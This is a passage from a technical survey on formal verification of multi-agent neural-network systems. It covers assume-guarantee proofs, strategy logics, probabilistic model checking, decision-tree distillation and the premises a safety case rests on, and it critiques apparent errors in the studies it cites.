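e₁′ = 0.5e₁ + 0.2e₂ + w₁,  e₂′ = 0.5e₂ + 0.2e₁ + w₂.

If we know only that the second cart is somewhere within 4 of its target, the first could reach 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.1, and the proof fails. If we assume that the second cart is within 0.4, the first reaches at most 0.2 + 0.08 + 0.1 = 0.38. The same calculation with the carts exchanged justifies the assumption. Since both start within 0.4, both stay there forever. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each agent's proof relies on an assumption about the others that their proofs must establish.

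The argument is valid, though it looks circular, because the assumption concerns the present step and the guarantee concerns the next one. Without that delay it can fail. If a rigid bar joins the carts so that they can only leave their limits at the same moment, then each cart stays inside if the other does, yet both can still leave.

Finding a suitable assumption can also take work. With a stronger spring that adds 0.3 times the other cart's distance, a limit of 0.4 no longer works, because a cart could reach 0.42. A limit of 0.5 works, since 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.5, and is still tight enough to guarantee the gap. For trained agents with memory, the assumption might have to describe how the others move over time, not just where they are.

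*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) uses this idea to train teams. A contract gives one agent a subtask and specifies what the agent may rely on and what it must achieve. In the paper's maze, a knight, a king and a rook hold down pressure plates that open gates, so that the king can reach a throne. The method assumes non-interference, meaning that an agent that isn't taking part in the current subtask can idle without affecting the environment or the active agents. This holds in the maze because pieces may share a square. If they couldn't, an idle rook in a corridor might block the king, and training the agents separately wouldn't reveal the problem. The trained teams succeeded in every final evaluation, across three tasks with five training runs each, but these measured success rates don't prove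 that the teams will succeed in every run.

The problem doesn't arise for some properties because they concern only each agent's own choice. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, check each recurrent agent separately for whether it might choose an undesired action in a given situation. A minimum distance between two agents, however, depends on what both of them do. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) checks simplified policies in pairs, but it estimates the neighbors' behavior from data instead of proving the assumptions about them.

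Certificates can also be local. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, train controllers together with certificates that depend on each agent's current neighbors, and reuse both in systems with the same local structure. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) reports the time such reuse can save. For a platoon of 50 vehicles, verification took 1,108 seconds on average, while retraining and verifying the whole system exceeded the four-hour limit. When a new group of vehicles joined an already trained platoon, reuse cut verification time from 236 seconds to 61. These methods train the controllers to fit the certificates, whereas the verifier of an MN-MAS has to check the policies as given.

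### The Simple Spread experiment

Hosseini and colleagues encoded all the agents together. They tested teams of two and four, with each agent starting anywhere in a square whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. Both of their formulas concern only the first agent. Let p mean that it is near a landmark, with horizontal and vertical distances that add up to at most 0.1. For t from 0 to 9, they checked:

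- □≤ᵗ◇≤ᵗp: at every step up to t, the agent is near a landmark or will be within the next t steps.
- ◇≤ᵗ□≤ᵗp: at some step no later than t, the agent is near a landmark, and it remains near one for the next t steps.

Every check needed the MILP solver, and the running time grew almost exponentially with t for both teams. According to the paper, the second formula holds for both teams and the first fails.

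These verdicts can't both be correct, because any path that satisfies the second formula also satisfies the first. If the agent is near a landmark from some step i ≤ t to step i + t, it is near one at step t. Every window in the first formula contains step t, so the first formula holds.

The most likely explanation is that the paper swapped the formulas. It describes "reaches and remains" before "always eventually reaches" but prints the formulas in the opposite order. If the formula that holds is the one about returning, the verdicts are consistent, and the agent keeps coming back to a landmark but doesn't always stay. That would be a weak result, since one visit at step t is enough to satisfy the formula.

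Swapping the formulas doesn't explain the result for t = 1. With two landmarks on the plane, an agent that starts in a corner is 1.5 from the nearer one, measured as horizontal plus vertical distance. Both formulas require it to be near a landmark at step 1, so it would have to cover 1.4 in a single step, in a square only 2 wide. The paper's expansion of the operators starts counting one step later, which would give the agent two steps. The paper doesn't give the agents' speed, so the reported True for the smallest values of t needs an explanation.

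Neither formula tests whether the team covers all the landmarks or avoids collisions. The other agents matter only because the first agent observes them and might collide with them. A verifier could therefore try dropping their networks and letting them move arbitrarily, which would cut the hidden numbers in the four-agent system from 64 to 16. This is an over-approximation, so a proof would also hold for the trained team, but a counterexample might rely on moves the trained team would never make.

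### Any number of identical agents

A robot swarm may gain or lose members while it runs, so a proof for four agents may not be enough. Checking larger swarms one size at a time would never cover every size. Kouvaros and colleagues solve this problem for identical neural-symbolic agents, which perceive through a neural network and choose actions by conventional rules.

Their model describes one agent as a template, and a system of size n contains n copies that all start in the same state. An agent's next state depends on its own state and action, the environment's action and the set of actions that the agents performed. An agent can therefore react to some agent guarding the colony, but not to which agents are guarding or how many.

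This restriction makes a finite reduction possible. If a property concerns any m agents, for example that any two are still alive after k steps, it is enough to check agents 1 to m, because the agents are identical. A single "zero-one agent" replaces all the others. It records which template states they occupy, but not how many agents are in each. If its state contains "healthy and willing to guard", the agents in that template state may all guard, all rest, or split between the two at the next step.

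The combined system can reproduce every behavior of any real system with more than m agents. Conversely, for any fixed number of steps, a large enough real system can reproduce every behavior of the combined one. The check then depends on the property:

- If the property must hold on all paths, we check the combined system and the real system with exactly m agents. The property holds for every size from m upward if and only if it holds in both.
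- If the property must hold on some path, we find the smallest size n at which the real system can reproduce the combined one for the required number of steps. We then check every size from m to n.

The method can also find an emergence threshold, a number of agents at and above which the property always holds. For "on all paths" properties, the threshold is m + 1 if the combined system satisfies the property, and otherwise no threshold exists.

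Kouvaros and colleagues tested this on a guarding game. Agents start with three health points and can have at most four. An agent loses two points by guarding and regains one by resting, but if nobody guards, every agent loses three. An agent with no points left dies. A network with two hidden layers of four ReLU units takes an agent's health as input and determines whether the agent volunteers. A volunteer may guard or rest.

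The first property was that two given agents can both survive k steps on some path. For k = 2 it holds in every colony of at least two agents. For k = 3, 4 and 5 it fails with two agents but holds with three or more. With two agents, one guards first, which leaves it with one point and the other with four. The other has to guard next, which leaves both with two points. At the third step, whoever guards dies, and if neither guards, both die.

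Three agents can take turns:

| After step | Guard at this step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | A | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | A | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | B | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The health points after step 5 are the same as after step 2. If the network always volunteers at three and four points, the agents can repeat this rotation forever. That goes beyond the published result, which covers only five steps.

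The second property is that all of the given agents survive on every path. It fails after a single step, because every volunteer might choose to rest. This can happen in a colony of any size, so no emergence threshold exists.

The largest checks still took a long time. Refuting the second property for three agents after five steps took 2,197 seconds, although the network has only eight ReLU units. The zero-one agent's state is a set of template states, and the 15 template states in this game already allow 32,767 non-empty sets. Real-valued memory could add new template states at every step. The method also covers only a fixed number of steps, and it doesn't apply to agents that start in different places or react to the distance to a particular neighbor.

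### Fixed policies and possible strategies

Everything so far concerns policies already fixed by training. A designer may instead want to know whether any policies could reach the goal. If a trained team fails, more training might help, or the agents' sensors might make success impossible.

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express this second question. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the agents in group A have a joint strategy that enforces φ, whatever the other agents do. For the carts, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩□(|e₁| ≤ 0.45) means that the first cart can keep itself within 0.45 of its target.

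The answer depends on what the agents can observe and remember. An agent with perfect recall can use its entire history of observations, so it has to choose the same action in two situations only if the histories that led to them look the same to it. Histories can be arbitrarily long, and longer histories make more strategies possible.

### Why the strategy question is undecidable

With partial observation and perfect recall, no algorithm can answer every ATL question, even if the system has finitely many states. The earlier undecidability result relied instead on a closed loop that stored a Turing machine's tape in the digits of real numbers. If the policies are fixed and the system has finitely many joint states, an algorithm can decide whether any given LTL formula holds.

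Researchers had cited the strategy result for years on the basis of unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) gave a formal proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. In their three-agent game, agents 1 and 2 cooperate, and the formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩□ok holds if they can avoid a single error state forever, whatever agent 3 does.

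Agent 3's choices determine which cell of a Turing machine's tape a run represents. No single run contains the whole tape, but all the possible runs of the same length together do. A strategy must specify what to do in each of them, and the rules force it to move the machine's head correctly from cell to cell. A move to the right works as follows:

1. In the run for the cell under the head, agent 1 must choose the action that names the machine's next move. Any other action leads to the error state.
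2. Agent 1 can't distinguish this run from one that represents the border to the next cell, so it must choose the same action there.
3. At the border, agent 2 must then name the same move to avoid the error state.
4. Agent 2 can't distinguish the border run from the run for the next cell. Its action there places the head on that cell.

The two agents can avoid the error state forever exactly when the Turing machine never halts. An algorithm for the strategy question would therefore solve the halting problem.

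This argument requires agents with unlimited memory. If they could use only their current observations, a finite game would have finitely many joint strategies, and a computer could try them all. The proof also requires each agent to observe something that the other can't. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that the question becomes decidable, even for a richer version of ATL, when observations are hierarchical, meaning that the agents can be ranked so that each observes everything the next one does. A commander who receives every scout's report fits this pattern only if the scouts can also be ranked among themselves.

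### Bounded strategies for two aircraft

The strategy question is easier when the number of steps is bounded. In 2020, Akintunde and colleagues added a bounded form of ATL to VENMAS, their tool for neural-symbolic agents. The formula ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩Xᵏφ means that the agents in group Γ can bring about φ at step k. The tool translates it into MILPs, much as it does for bounded CTL. As with bounded CTL, the problem is known to be PSPACE-hard and in coNEXPTIME.

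The number of agents affects the translation because a state can have b^(K+1) successors if each of K agents and the environment can choose among b actions. The encoding has to compare these successors, since the formula requires that some choice by the group works against every choice by the others.

Akintunde and colleagues tested two aircraft that each follow their own VerticalCAS advisories. Each pilot chooses between two accelerations every second, which gives four combinations per second and 1,024 sequences over five seconds. One aircraft is descending and the other climbing, both at 5 feet per second, and they start within 100 feet of each other vertically. One property they checked was whether the descending pilot can bring about a vertical separation of more than 100 feet after k seconds.

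When the descending aircraft started about 50 or 90 feet below the other, the monolithic encoding checked each of the five seconds of the encounter in less than ten seconds of computing time. When it started about 10 feet below or 30 feet above, neither encoding could finish checking the fourth second within an hour. Adding a second aircraft and a strategy question therefore made even a four-second check too hard in some encounters.

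A True answer also doesn't guarantee a strategy that the agents can follow using only their observations, because the definition lets an agent choose its action separately in each complete state, even if it can't distinguish those states. For example, under this definition, the cart whose sensor shows only its distance from the target has a strategy for staying within 0.45 at the next step, although no memoryless policy can meet that limit on both sides. Akintunde and colleagues state that their strategies are "non-uniform", the technical term for this freedom. A False answer is more informative, because if no strategy works with this freedom, none works without it.

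### Building a controller under partial observation

Synthesis constructs a strategy as well as checking whether one exists. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) covers the case of one controller whose task must end after finitely many steps, specified in LTLf, a version of LTL for finite runs. The controller observes only some of its true-or-false inputs and must succeed whatever the hidden ones are.

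In one example, the controller observes an input i and sets an output o, but it can't observe another input u. If u is true at the last step, o must have matched i at some point. If u is false at the last step, i or o must have been true at some point. A controller that could observe u would always finish in one step, but one that can't may need two. If i is false, it first sets o to false, which matches i, and then sets o to true at the next step. It has then met both requirements and can stop without knowing u.

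The usual method tracks a belief state, which is the set of all situations consistent with the observations so far. An automaton for the specification with N states can produce up to 2ᴺ belief states. Earlier tools built them all before looking for a winning strategy. Alon and colleagues build them only as the search needs them, and stop as soon as they have an answer. In their experiments, their tool was much faster than the previous best, but the worst case is still doubly exponential in the length of the specification, as it is with full observation.

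The method would need major changes to handle a team of neural agents. It works with true-or-false variables, not real-valued positions and hidden states. Its belief states also describe what a single controller knows, so two controllers with different sensors would have different belief states, and each would have to plan for what the other might believe.

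## Probabilities and simplified models as alternatives

The proofs so far cover every possible wind, so even one very unlikely path can refute a property. A probabilistic analysis instead measures how likely a violation is. Another way to make the problem easier is to replace the networks with simpler models and check those.

### Random wind

Suppose each gust is an independent random number, uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. In the worst case, the first cart may never come within 0.05 of its target, because a constant gust of 0.1 can hold it at 0.2. With random wind, it comes that close with probability 1:

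1. After two steps, the cart is within 0.25 of its target, whatever the wind did.
2. From 0.25, the cart's own move takes it to 0.125, and any gust between −0.1 and −0.075 then brings it within 0.05. These gusts make up one eighth of the range. From closer positions, the chance is at least as large.
3. Every further step therefore succeeds with probability at least 1/8, whatever happened before. The probability of n misses in a row is at most (7/8)ⁿ, which is about 0.13% for n = 50 and tends to zero.

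The model still allows the path with constant wind, but the paths that never come within 0.05 have a combined probability of zero.

This argument relies on the gusts being independent. If one random gust persists for the whole run, a cart that starts at 0.4 comes within 0.05 only if that gust is below 0.025, which has a probability of 62.5%.

Randomness helps less with "always" properties. Suppose a cart starts on its target and must always stay within 0.19 of it. Only a series of strong gusts can push it further, but over any few steps such a series has at least some fixed, tiny probability. The cart therefore breaks the limit with probability 1 over an infinite run. For safety properties, the probability of a failure before some deadline is usually more informative.

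A worst-case analysis is appropriate when nobody knows how often the gusts occur, when an opponent can choose them, or when the requirement allows no failures. If the requirement allows a certain failure rate and there is enough data to estimate the distribution of gusts, including how successive gusts depend on each other, a probabilistic analysis is appropriate. Many systems need both. For example, if the wind is random but a pilot's reactions are unknown, we can calculate the highest probability of a collision over all possible reactions.

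### Calculating a probability

A Markov chain gives the probability of each possible next state. A Markov decision process also contains choices without probabilities, such as the pilot's reactions. For a Markov chain, the probability pₖ(s) of reaching a goal within k steps from state s is 1 if s is already in the goal. Otherwise p₀(s) = 0, and

pₖ(s) = Σ P(s, s′) pₖ₋₁(s′),

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ and the sum covers all next states.

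Suppose the wind takes only the values −0.1, 0 and 0.1, each with probability 1/3, and the cart starts at 0.4. After one step it is at 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The next step brings it within 0.05 of its target with probability 2/3 from 0.1, 1/3 from 0.2 and 1/3 from 0.3. The probability of success within two steps is the average of these, 4/9.

Specifications for such models often use probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). For example, P≥0.99[◇≤⁵⁰ goal] requires the system to reach the goal within 50 steps with probability at least 99%.

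If the environment has finitely many states, a tool can query a trained network in each reachable state and record its action, which turns the closed loop into a Markov chain. *COOL-MC* (2026) describes a tool that does this for single agents and passes the chain to the model checker Storm. The network's size matters little because the tool needs only its outputs, but a large number of states can be a serious obstacle. Gross (2025), in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, extended the approach to agents that take turns and found that it scaled better than checking the whole game as one model.

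### Games with neural perception

Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, kept the environment continuous and used a neural network for one agent's perception. In their model, two agents with opposed goals choose actions at the same time. One agent sees everything, while the other sees the environment only through a trained ReLU classifier, which assigns each state to one of finitely many categories, called percepts.

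In one example, a vehicle approaches a pedestrian. A classifier uses the pedestrian's last two positions to label them "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely" to cross. The vehicle can observe its own speed and this label, but not the pedestrian's exact position. The pedestrian has full information, which makes the analysis a worst case for the vehicle.

The first agent keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the states that fit its observations. Yan and colleagues represent it with weighted particles. For example, the vehicle might give a weight of 0.6 to one pedestrian position and 0.4 to another. If the next percept could only have followed from the second position, all the weight moves there. The update also depends on the vehicle's assumption about how the pedestrian chooses actions. If both agents had partial information, each would need beliefs about the other's beliefs. The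 model avoids this because the fully informed agent can reconstruct the other's belief.

The method calculates the largest expected reward that the first agent can guarantee, with a reward after t steps multiplied by βᵗ for some discount factor β below 1. It keeps lower and upper bounds on this value. In each round, it follows the game forward to beliefs where the gap between the bounds matters most and tightens them there. This is possible because the classifier is piecewise linear and so divides the environment into finitely many polyhedra, each with a single percept. Both bounds are always valid, and Yan and colleagues proved that the gap eventually falls below any chosen size.

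In the second example, a pursuer earns a reward of 100 for each step it shares a grid cell with an evader. Its classifier has one hidden layer of 14 ReLU units and identifies which of nine cells the pursuer is in.

| Game | β | Time | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pursuer | 0.7 | 15 min | 5.07 | 9.18 |
| One pursuer | 0.7 | 120 min | 5.28 | 6.63 |
| One pursuer | 0.9 | 120 min | 22.4 | 58.9 |
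| One pursuer, less accurate classifier | 0.99 | 3 min | 34.97 | 35.97 |
| Two pursuers | 0.7 | 120 min | 14.1 | 39.9 |
| Vehicle and pedestrian | 0.7 | 120 min | 620.5 | 666.7 |

A single capture after eight steps is worth 100 × 0.7⁸, or about 5.8, which lies between the bounds in the second row. Only the game with the less accurate classifier reached the required precision within the two-hour limit. Each initial belief consisted of one or two exact states, whereas the proofs for the carts cover a range of starting positions.

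With the less accurate classifier, an opponent can also exploit perception errors. The pursuer repeatedly misidentifies its own cell and avoids moves that it wrongly believes would take it off the grid, so the evader settles in a cell that the pursuer will never visit.

Discounted rewards are a poor substitute for a safety property. The penalty for a crash is 200, but with β = 0.7 a crash ten steps later reduces the value by less than 6. A vehicle can therefore have a value close to the maximum and still be certain to crash. The method also computes a new strategy for the agent, so it doesn't verify an already trained policy. *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2024) uses the same model to compute strategies while the game is running.

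Other methods construct policies for a temporal specification directly. *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues, 2023) maximizes a reward while keeping the probability of satisfying a formula of LTLf, the finite-run version of LTL, sufficiently high. It covers single agents and teams whose members have different information. The solution can be a mixture of policies, from which the agent picks one at random before it starts. A mixture with a 90% chance of a policy that always satisfies the formula and a 10% chance of one that never does would meet a 90% requirement, although the agent would be certain to fail whenever it picked the second policy.

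### Uncertain probabilities

Probabilities estimated from data can be wrong. Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, study whether a group of agents has a strategy that works for every set of probabilities within a given margin of error. The agents observe the system only partially, and the system has finitely many states. The specifications use a probabilistic version of ATL, the logic of strategies from the previous section.

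In their example, two companies share a river whose water quality is low, normal or high. Each company either treats its wastewater or discharges it untreated. The quality rises if both treat it and falls if both discharge it. If only one treats it, normal quality becomes high or low with equal probability. When quality is normal, one company can therefore guarantee a 50% chance of high quality at the next step by treating its wastewater. If every probability may be off by up to 5 percentage points, this guarantee drops to 45% and a requirement of 50% fails. The two companies together can still guarantee a 95% chance.

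Errors may also be linked. Suppose that when only one company treats its water, normal quality becomes high with probability 0.5 + x, and high quality stays high with probability 0.75 − x, for the same unknown x between 0 and 0.25. The probability of high quality after two steps is then at least

(0.5 + x)(0.75 − x) ≥ 0.375.

If we ignored the link between the probabilities and let each vary separately between 0.5 and 0.75, we could guarantee a probability of only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Separate intervals are easier to analyze but can make a system look worse than it is.

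Unlimited memory would make the strategy question undecidable, so Berthon and colleagues limit each strategy to a finite automaton with a given number of states. Such an automaton is more powerful than a memory of the last k observations. Suppose an agent sees a red or blue light, waits for an unknown time and then has to choose the matching color. An automaton with two states can remember the color for any length of time, but an agent that remembers only the last k observations forgets it if the wait is long enough.

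| Possible errors | Probability of reaching a state, for all strategies | Strategy formulas with bounded memory |
|---|---|---|
| Each probability off by at most ε | P | Σ₂ᴾ |
| A fixed number of shared unknowns, such as x | NP ∩ coNP | Σ₂ᴾ |
| Any number of shared unknowns | ∀ℝ | ∃∀∃ℝ |

Algorithms can solve problems in P in polynomial time. Problems in Σ₂ᴾ have the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?", with finitely many choices and replies. Problems in ∀ℝ involve deciding whether a condition built from polynomials holds for all real values of its variables, and ∃∀∃ℝ allows "there is" and "for all" to alternate. The two Σ₂ᴾ results assume that the group doesn't choose its actions at random. All the entries in the table are upper bounds without matching lower bounds, so the problems may be easier than listed.

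If training has already fixed all the policies, there is no need to search for a strategy. With finite memory and separate errors of at most ε, calculating the worst-case probability of reaching a bad state takes time polynomial in the number of joint states, which include the agents' memory. For a recurrent network with real-valued memory, a verifier would first need a finite model. Berthon and colleagues provide no tool or experiments.

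### Estimating from samples

Sampling avoids the need for a finite model. Marzari and Marchesini estimate how often a recurrent agent's memory could lead it to an undesired action in a given situation. They run the policy to collect hidden states, train a classifier to recognize which ones can occur, and test the policy on random hidden states that the classifier accepts. Calculating this frequency exactly would be #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the assignments that make a Boolean formula true.

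Sampling gives a guarantee of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε of the true value". By Hoeffding's inequality, about 38,000 independent samples are enough for an error of at most one percentage point with 99.9% confidence, whatever the size of the network. But this guarantee is too loose to distinguish a violation rate of zero from one of half a percent.

Their estimate is also a share of the volume of possible hidden states, and a policy may visit a small region very often. For a team, they report the worst agent's share, but if four agents each have a 1% chance of an undesired action, the chance that at least one takes such an action could be as high as 4%.

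Sampling can be much faster than exact analysis. The survey by Marzari and colleagues compares methods for finding all the inputs on which a network makes an unsafe choice. On VCAS, an aircraft benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a sampling method found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. But much of this speedup comes from accepting an incomplete answer, since PREMAP, a method based on bound propagation, found 90.8% in 12.8 seconds without any error.

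### Distilling a team into decision trees

Distillation trains a simple model to imitate a complex one. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal apply this method to teams of drones that learned to send each other messages. Three to seven drones move on a 20 × 20 grid and have 200 steps to capture three fixed targets. Each drone can detect targets within two cells and sends one of 128 possible messages to the drones within eight cells.

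The method has four stages:

1. It describes each situation by 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received.
2. It trains one decision tree per drone on 100,000 recorded decisions. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the features and ends at a leaf that names an action. With five drones, each tree has about 1,800 questions.
3. It translates the trees into a Markov chain for the model checker PRISM. The drones start at random positions. At each leaf, the model takes the tree's action with a measured probability, 94% on average, and otherwise picks another action at random.
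4. It calculates collision probabilities for pairs of drones, with the other drones' behavior estimated from simulations, and adds the results. The sum is an upper bound on the probability of any collision if the figures for the pairs are correct.

For five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of recorded situations not used for training. Without the hand-designed features, the figure was 78.2%. The original policies are recurrent, but the trees have no hidden state. The trees can use a few features of the last five steps, but fewer than 5% of their questions involve these features.

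The model met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety, and the check took 52 minutes. Farooq and Iqbal then simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes.

| Property | Requirement | Tree model | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Boundary violation | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Minimum separation kept throughout | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
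| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| All targets captured within 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

One of the liveness results contradicts another. The paper reports that the drones meet a separate requirement to capture at least three targets with probability 70% or more. There are only three targets, and the paper evaluates all properties over 200 steps, so this is the same event as in the last row, which gives its probability as 43.8%.

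### From the tree back to the network

A proof about the trees applies to the networks only if the two behave alike. They produce the same run until they first disagree. If they disagree with probability ε at each step, the probability of any disagreement within H steps is at most Hε, so the network's collision probability is at most the tree's plus Hε. With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, Hε is 4.2, which makes the bound useless because no probability exceeds 1. To keep the total under the 1% limit, the two could disagree in at most 0.0035% of steps. With five drones, the allowed rate is even lower because each drone's network can disagree with its tree.

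Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that this bound is useless and rely on the simulations instead. But the simulations test the networks directly, so they would be evidence of a low collision rate even without the trees. The tree model adds a description that engineers can inspect and a fast way to recalculate probabilities for other starting positions.

The simulations also show a real difference between the trees and the networks. The paper states that the safety results agree within their 95% confidence intervals, but each difference is larger than its listed margin. For example, the separation figures differ by 0.6 points, with a margin of 0.29. The tree model gives the worse figure in all six comparisons, so its results happened to be conservative here.

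Another error concerns the estimated behavior of the other drones. For seven drones, the paper calculates that errors in the 21 pairs could add up to 1.68 percentage points to the collision probability. That alone would exceed 1%, yet the paper concludes that the total stays well below 1%.

### Models that contain the original behavior

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also replace the network with a simpler model, but theirs provably covers everything the network can do. Their policies choose actions at random, with probabilities that a network computes from the state. The method groups states into polyhedra and uses MILP to find lower and upper bounds on the probability of each action within each group. It also over-approximates where each action can lead. This produces an interval Markov decision process, a finite model whose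 transitions have ranges of probabilities.

Suppose a robot stays in one group of states near a ledge, where the network makes it step over the edge with a probability between 1% and 3%, depending on its exact position. The model assumes the worst value at every step, so the probability of a fall within three steps is at most 1 − 0.97³, or about 8.7%. The true probability may be much lower. Bacci and Parker proved that the model never underestimates the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. If the bound is too high to be useful, their method splits the groups into smaller ones, which narrows the ranges.

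This guarantee does not require simulating the original network, but it covers a narrower problem than the drone study does. It applies to a single agent, does not account for partial observation, and assumes a deterministic environment.

A simplified model can also leave out some behavior, as long as we know how much. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) builds a Markov chain from a network that generates sequences one item at a time. It discards unlikely continuations and proves a bound on the resulting error. For example, if the discarded continuations have a total probability of 1%, the true probability of a bad outcome is at most one percentage point above the calculated one.

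Distillation could gain a similar guarantee. Each leaf of a decision tree corresponds to a region of situations, so a verifier could compute every action the network might choose in that region and let the model take any of them. A proof about the model would then cover the network too. For the drones, this would mean checking about 1,800 regions per agent. Because the trees omit the networks' hidden states, the verifier would also need bounds on the hidden states that can occur in each region.

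## What a proof contributes to safety assurance

When a sound verifier proves that an MN-MAS satisfies a formula, the formula holds on every path from every initial joint state. But the result applies only to the model, and a real machine may behave in ways the model leaves out.

Engineers in safety-critical industries often have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A proof can supply part of that argument, but it applies to the real machine only under six premises:

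1. The environment model allows everything that the real environment can do.
2. Every real run starts in a state that the model includes.
3. The real sensors give only readings that the model allows.
4. Every run that satisfies the formula is safe.
5. Rounding has not made the verdict wrong, either in the solver or in the running network.
6. The deployed policy is the one that the verifier checked.

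The cart example shows how wrong a premise can be before the proof fails. The carts stay at least 1 apart as long as each is within 0.5 of its target. With wind of up to W, a cart within 0.5 of its target ends its next step within 0.25 + W of it, so the proof works for any W up to 0.25. Similar calculations give limits for other premises.

| Premise | Assumed value | Requirement holds for |
|---|---|---|
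| Strongest gust | 0.1 | up to 0.25 |
| Greatest starting distance | 0.4 | up to 0.5 |
| Greatest sensor error | 0 | up to 0.3 |
| Share of the distance that the policy corrects | 0.5 | 0.2 to 1.8 |

If any of these limits is exceeded, some path breaks the requirement. Each limit applies when only that premise is loosened, so if gusts can reach 0.2, the sensor error can be at most 0.1. A verdict of True doesn't include these margins, but an engineer can find them by repeating the check with looser premises.

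### The environment model

Hosseini and colleagues gave no error margin for their piecewise linear approximations of the physics. How much this matters depends on whether the system corrects errors or amplifies them. Suppose the model gets each step wrong by up to 0.001. In the carts' closed loop, each step halves existing errors, so the total stays below 0.002. If each step instead enlarges existing errors by 10%, the total after t steps can reach

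0.001 × (1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1ᵗ⁻¹),

which is about 0.016 after ten steps and 1.16 after fifty. Adding the error to the model as non-determinism, as described earlier for sin θ, avoids this problem.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay that defends the use of proofs for AI safety, describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model. The developers approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. The robot's success shows that the model is usually close, but a proof would require a certified bound on the model's worst-case error, which the approximation doesn't have.

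For many environments, nobody has written down equations. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models that are predictive and can be formally analysed, and points to recent methods for learning models whose error can be measured. Such a measurement would help a safety case, though it may not hold in situations missing from the training data.

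### Initial states and restarts

The Cart Pole experiment shows how easily a description of the initial states can go wrong. Hosseini and colleagues write that the pole starts vertically, at θ = π/2 (90 degrees), but also that θ always lies between −2π/15 and 2π/15 (24 degrees either way). No initial state satisfies both conditions, so there are no paths and every formula is true. The code can't have used this description, because it returned False for one of the policies. It presumably treats θ = 0 as vertical. A simple safeguard is to have the solver find one complete run before attempting a proof, and to confirm that an obviously false formula fails.

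Memory adds a second risk, because a controller may restart in the middle of a run. The model pairs the initial hidden state only with initial states of the environment, but a restart resets the hidden state wherever the vehicle is.

To cover controller restarts, the model needs a transition that resets the memory at any step. The recurrent cart from earlier, whose sensor doesn't show which side of the target it is on, starts 0.4 from the target and moves 0.2 to the right as a test. Even with a gust, it ends at most 0.7 from the target, and later it stays within 0.45. If the controller restarts when the cart is 0.45 to the right, the cart makes the test move again, and a gust can carry it to 0.75, which is farther than it goes on any path of the original model.

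### Sensors

The agents in Hosseini and colleagues' experiments receive exact positions and angles. Real sensors make errors, and a camera's error also depends on the network that interprets its images. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) verifies controllers against the worst possible errors within a bound.

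One example is an aircraft taxiing at 5 meters per second. A network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centerline and which way it is heading. Verifying the network on every image the camera might take would require a model of all those images. The method instead assumes that the estimate equals the true state plus an error e of limited size.

The method then works backward from a final time T to compute a value V for each state. V is the smallest distance to failure that the worst errors and disturbances can cause before T, where distance is negative inside the failure region. If V is positive at the start, the aircraft can't fail before T. When the controller is itself a neural network, the method bounds its outputs over all possible errors and lets an adversary choose any output within those bounds. This may produce false alarms, but it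 never misses a failure that the model allows.

The safety case must then show that the error stays within the bound. Lin and colleagues note that one can always choose a bound large enough to cover every error in deployment, but that this makes the analysis more cautious. A larger bound can also make the proof impossible. If glare can make a cart's sensor wrong by 0.4, the bound must be at least 0.4, but we can no longer prove that the cart keeps the required gap, because with errors that large it doesn't always do so.

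### The formula

A proof can be correct and still miss the hazard, as with the Cart Pole formula that limits the pole's angle on one side only. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, use the household rule that a robot must eventually turn off a stove that is on. In LTL this is

□(on → ◇off),

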